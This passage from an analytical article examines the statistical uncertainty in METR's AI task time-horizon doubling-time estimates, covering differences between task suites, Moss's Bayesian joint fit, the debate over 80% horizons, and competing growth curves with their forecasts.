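| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days (3.6 months) | none given |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days (2.9 months) | none given |

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons, almost the same as for 50% horizons. The two trends have the same slope if the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons stays roughly constant over time.

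The starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than anything the intervals cover. On TH1.0, the doubling time falls from 196 days for models since 2019 to 109 days for models since 2024. Progress may have sped up, and Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was already significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). But they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and someone who picks a starting date after looking at the chart can easily find a steep stretch. They recommended a change-point analysis, which tests whether the slope changed and accounts for the search over possible dates.

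The doubling time also depends on the suite. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on TH1.0 (4.7 doublings) and 61 times on TH1.1 (5.9 doublings), over the same 29 months. Because TH1.1 put the older and newer models further apart, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, about two old standard errors from the old estimate. That is a large change for two suites that share 155 tasks. In the rough calculation for single horizons, a similar overlap gave typical changes of 0.7 to 1 standard errors. METR attributes the change to a slightly different distribution of difficulty in the new tasks, and the two fits also use somewhat different sets of models. Either way, the interval from resampling TH1.0 gave a poor idea of how much the trend would move when METR revised the suite.

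In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days). This is within the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023, near the fast end. The new estimate doesn't show that progress has sped up since January, because METR changed the tasks as well as adding models. In the six-model example with independent errors, a true doubling time of 4 months would produce an estimate of 3.6 months or less about 22% of the time.

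The new suite relies on estimated human times, and errors in those estimates could also bias the fitted doubling time. If overestimated task lengths doubled only the newest of the six horizons, the fit would give a doubling time of 3.5 months when the true one was 4. Underestimates would make progress look slower than it is.

The choice between these trends affects forecasts, such as Cotra's January 2026 prediction of the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the newest models could do tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working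 week.

A time horizon of 5 hours in late November 2025 would grow in a year to 18 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, about 35 hours with 131 days (24 and 53 hours at the ends of that interval), and 86 hours with 89 days. The TH1.1 trend since 2023 therefore came closest to the observed outcome. Because this is only one outcome, measured on a different suite with mostly estimated task lengths, it is better evidence against the long-run trend than for any exact doubling time.

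### Moss's joint fit

METR's two-stage method first estimates each horizon and then fits a line to the estimates as if they were exact and equally reliable. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information and suggest that fitting the trend directly to the results could be more efficient. Jonas Moss does this in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

Moss's fit is a Bayesian version of item-response theory. Like Nguyen and Fithian's, it gives each model an ability and each task its own difficulty. It also gives each task a discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model's ability depends on its release date plus a random part. An unusually hard task affects the estimated ability of every model that attempted it, and because the fit estimates all of these quantities together, the shared errors carry through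 to the trend without a separate bootstrap.

When Moss models ability as growing linearly over time, which makes the horizon grow exponentially, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval: given the data and the assumptions of the fit, there is a 95% probability that the value lies inside it. METR's estimate for TH1.1 models since 2023 is also 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3. Because both analyses use largely the same results, their agreement is good evidence that METR's two-stage method isn't distorting the slope, but it doesn't indicate whether a different set of tasks would give the same slope.

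Moss warns that the credible interval is too narrow, because the fit treats every human time as known. The public data contain only an average time for each task, not the individual attempts. ErnestScribbler's results suggest the doubling time would change only a little, but they don't show how much wider its interval should be.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty succeeds less often on a randomly chosen task of that length, because very hard tasks lower its average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5. The joint fit gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for randomly chosen ones.

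Thomas Kwa replied that METR never calculates an average difficulty. It fits its curve to the results on all the tasks, so the hard ones already lower its 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR's figure doesn't describe tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that it fully accounts for the variation between tasks. Alexander Barry had built another Bayesian fit, which gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's fit produced such short horizons partly because it counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

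The disagreement over 80% horizons is large, but it hardly affects the doubling time, because dividing every model's horizon by the same factor only delays the date at which models reach a given horizon. The gap between 110 and 5 minutes is a factor of 22, or about 4.5 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that is a delay of 19 months, close to the 20 months between Moss's two sets of forecasts for exponential growth.

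### Four growth curves that fit equally well

A single doubling time describes progress only if growth is exponential. METR defends the exponential fit by comparing it with two alternatives for AI models released up to March 2025. In the first, the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year. In the second, it follows a hyperbolic curve, which approaches infinity at a finite date. Both fit the data much worse than the exponential does.

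Kwa and colleagues also considered two curves that look almost exactly like an exponential over a short enough period: a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself increases, and a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. They left both out because curves with more parameters would probably overfit 12 data points. That is a reasonable way to choose a simple summary of past progress, but it doesn't make the other curves less likely to describe the future.

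Moss fitted four versions to the TH1.1 results:

| Growth in ability over time | What happens to the horizon |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential growth with a constant doubling time |
| Quadratic | Growth faster than exponential, with shorter and shorter doubling times |
| Power law | Growth either faster or slower than exponential |
| Saturating | Growth that slows down and approaches a ceiling |

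Moss compared the four curves with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between the curves. The power law allows growth to be slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured faster. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the results contained almost no information about it.

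Kwa objected that METR has data going back to 2019 and some of these curves wouldn't fit the earlier models well. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined TH1.0 and TH1.1 data, and the scores were even closer, within about 3 points. But the older models introduced a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss thinks a line with a break around the release of o1 might fit better, but didn't try one.

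The shape of past growth also depends on how ability is converted to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's spline has a flat stretch, so in their model a jump from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less added ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in ability would then make the horizon grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and more slowly after that. A similar stretch among longer tasks could change the horizon's growth rate again, even if the pace of AI research stayed the same.

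The four curves agree closely about the past but give very different forecasts. The table shows when a model would reach a 50% horizon of one month and one of 125 years under each curve. Moss takes the 125-year threshold from forecasts of when AI could fully automate coding. The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold.

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) | Average doubling time between the two |
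|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) | 2.4 months |

The last column gives the average doubling time, which is the time between the two average dates divided by the 10.6 doublings from one month to 125 years. For the quadratic and the power law, this is well below the credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, even though both fit the existing results as well as the straight line does. That interval is valid only if growth is exponential, which METR's data can't establish.
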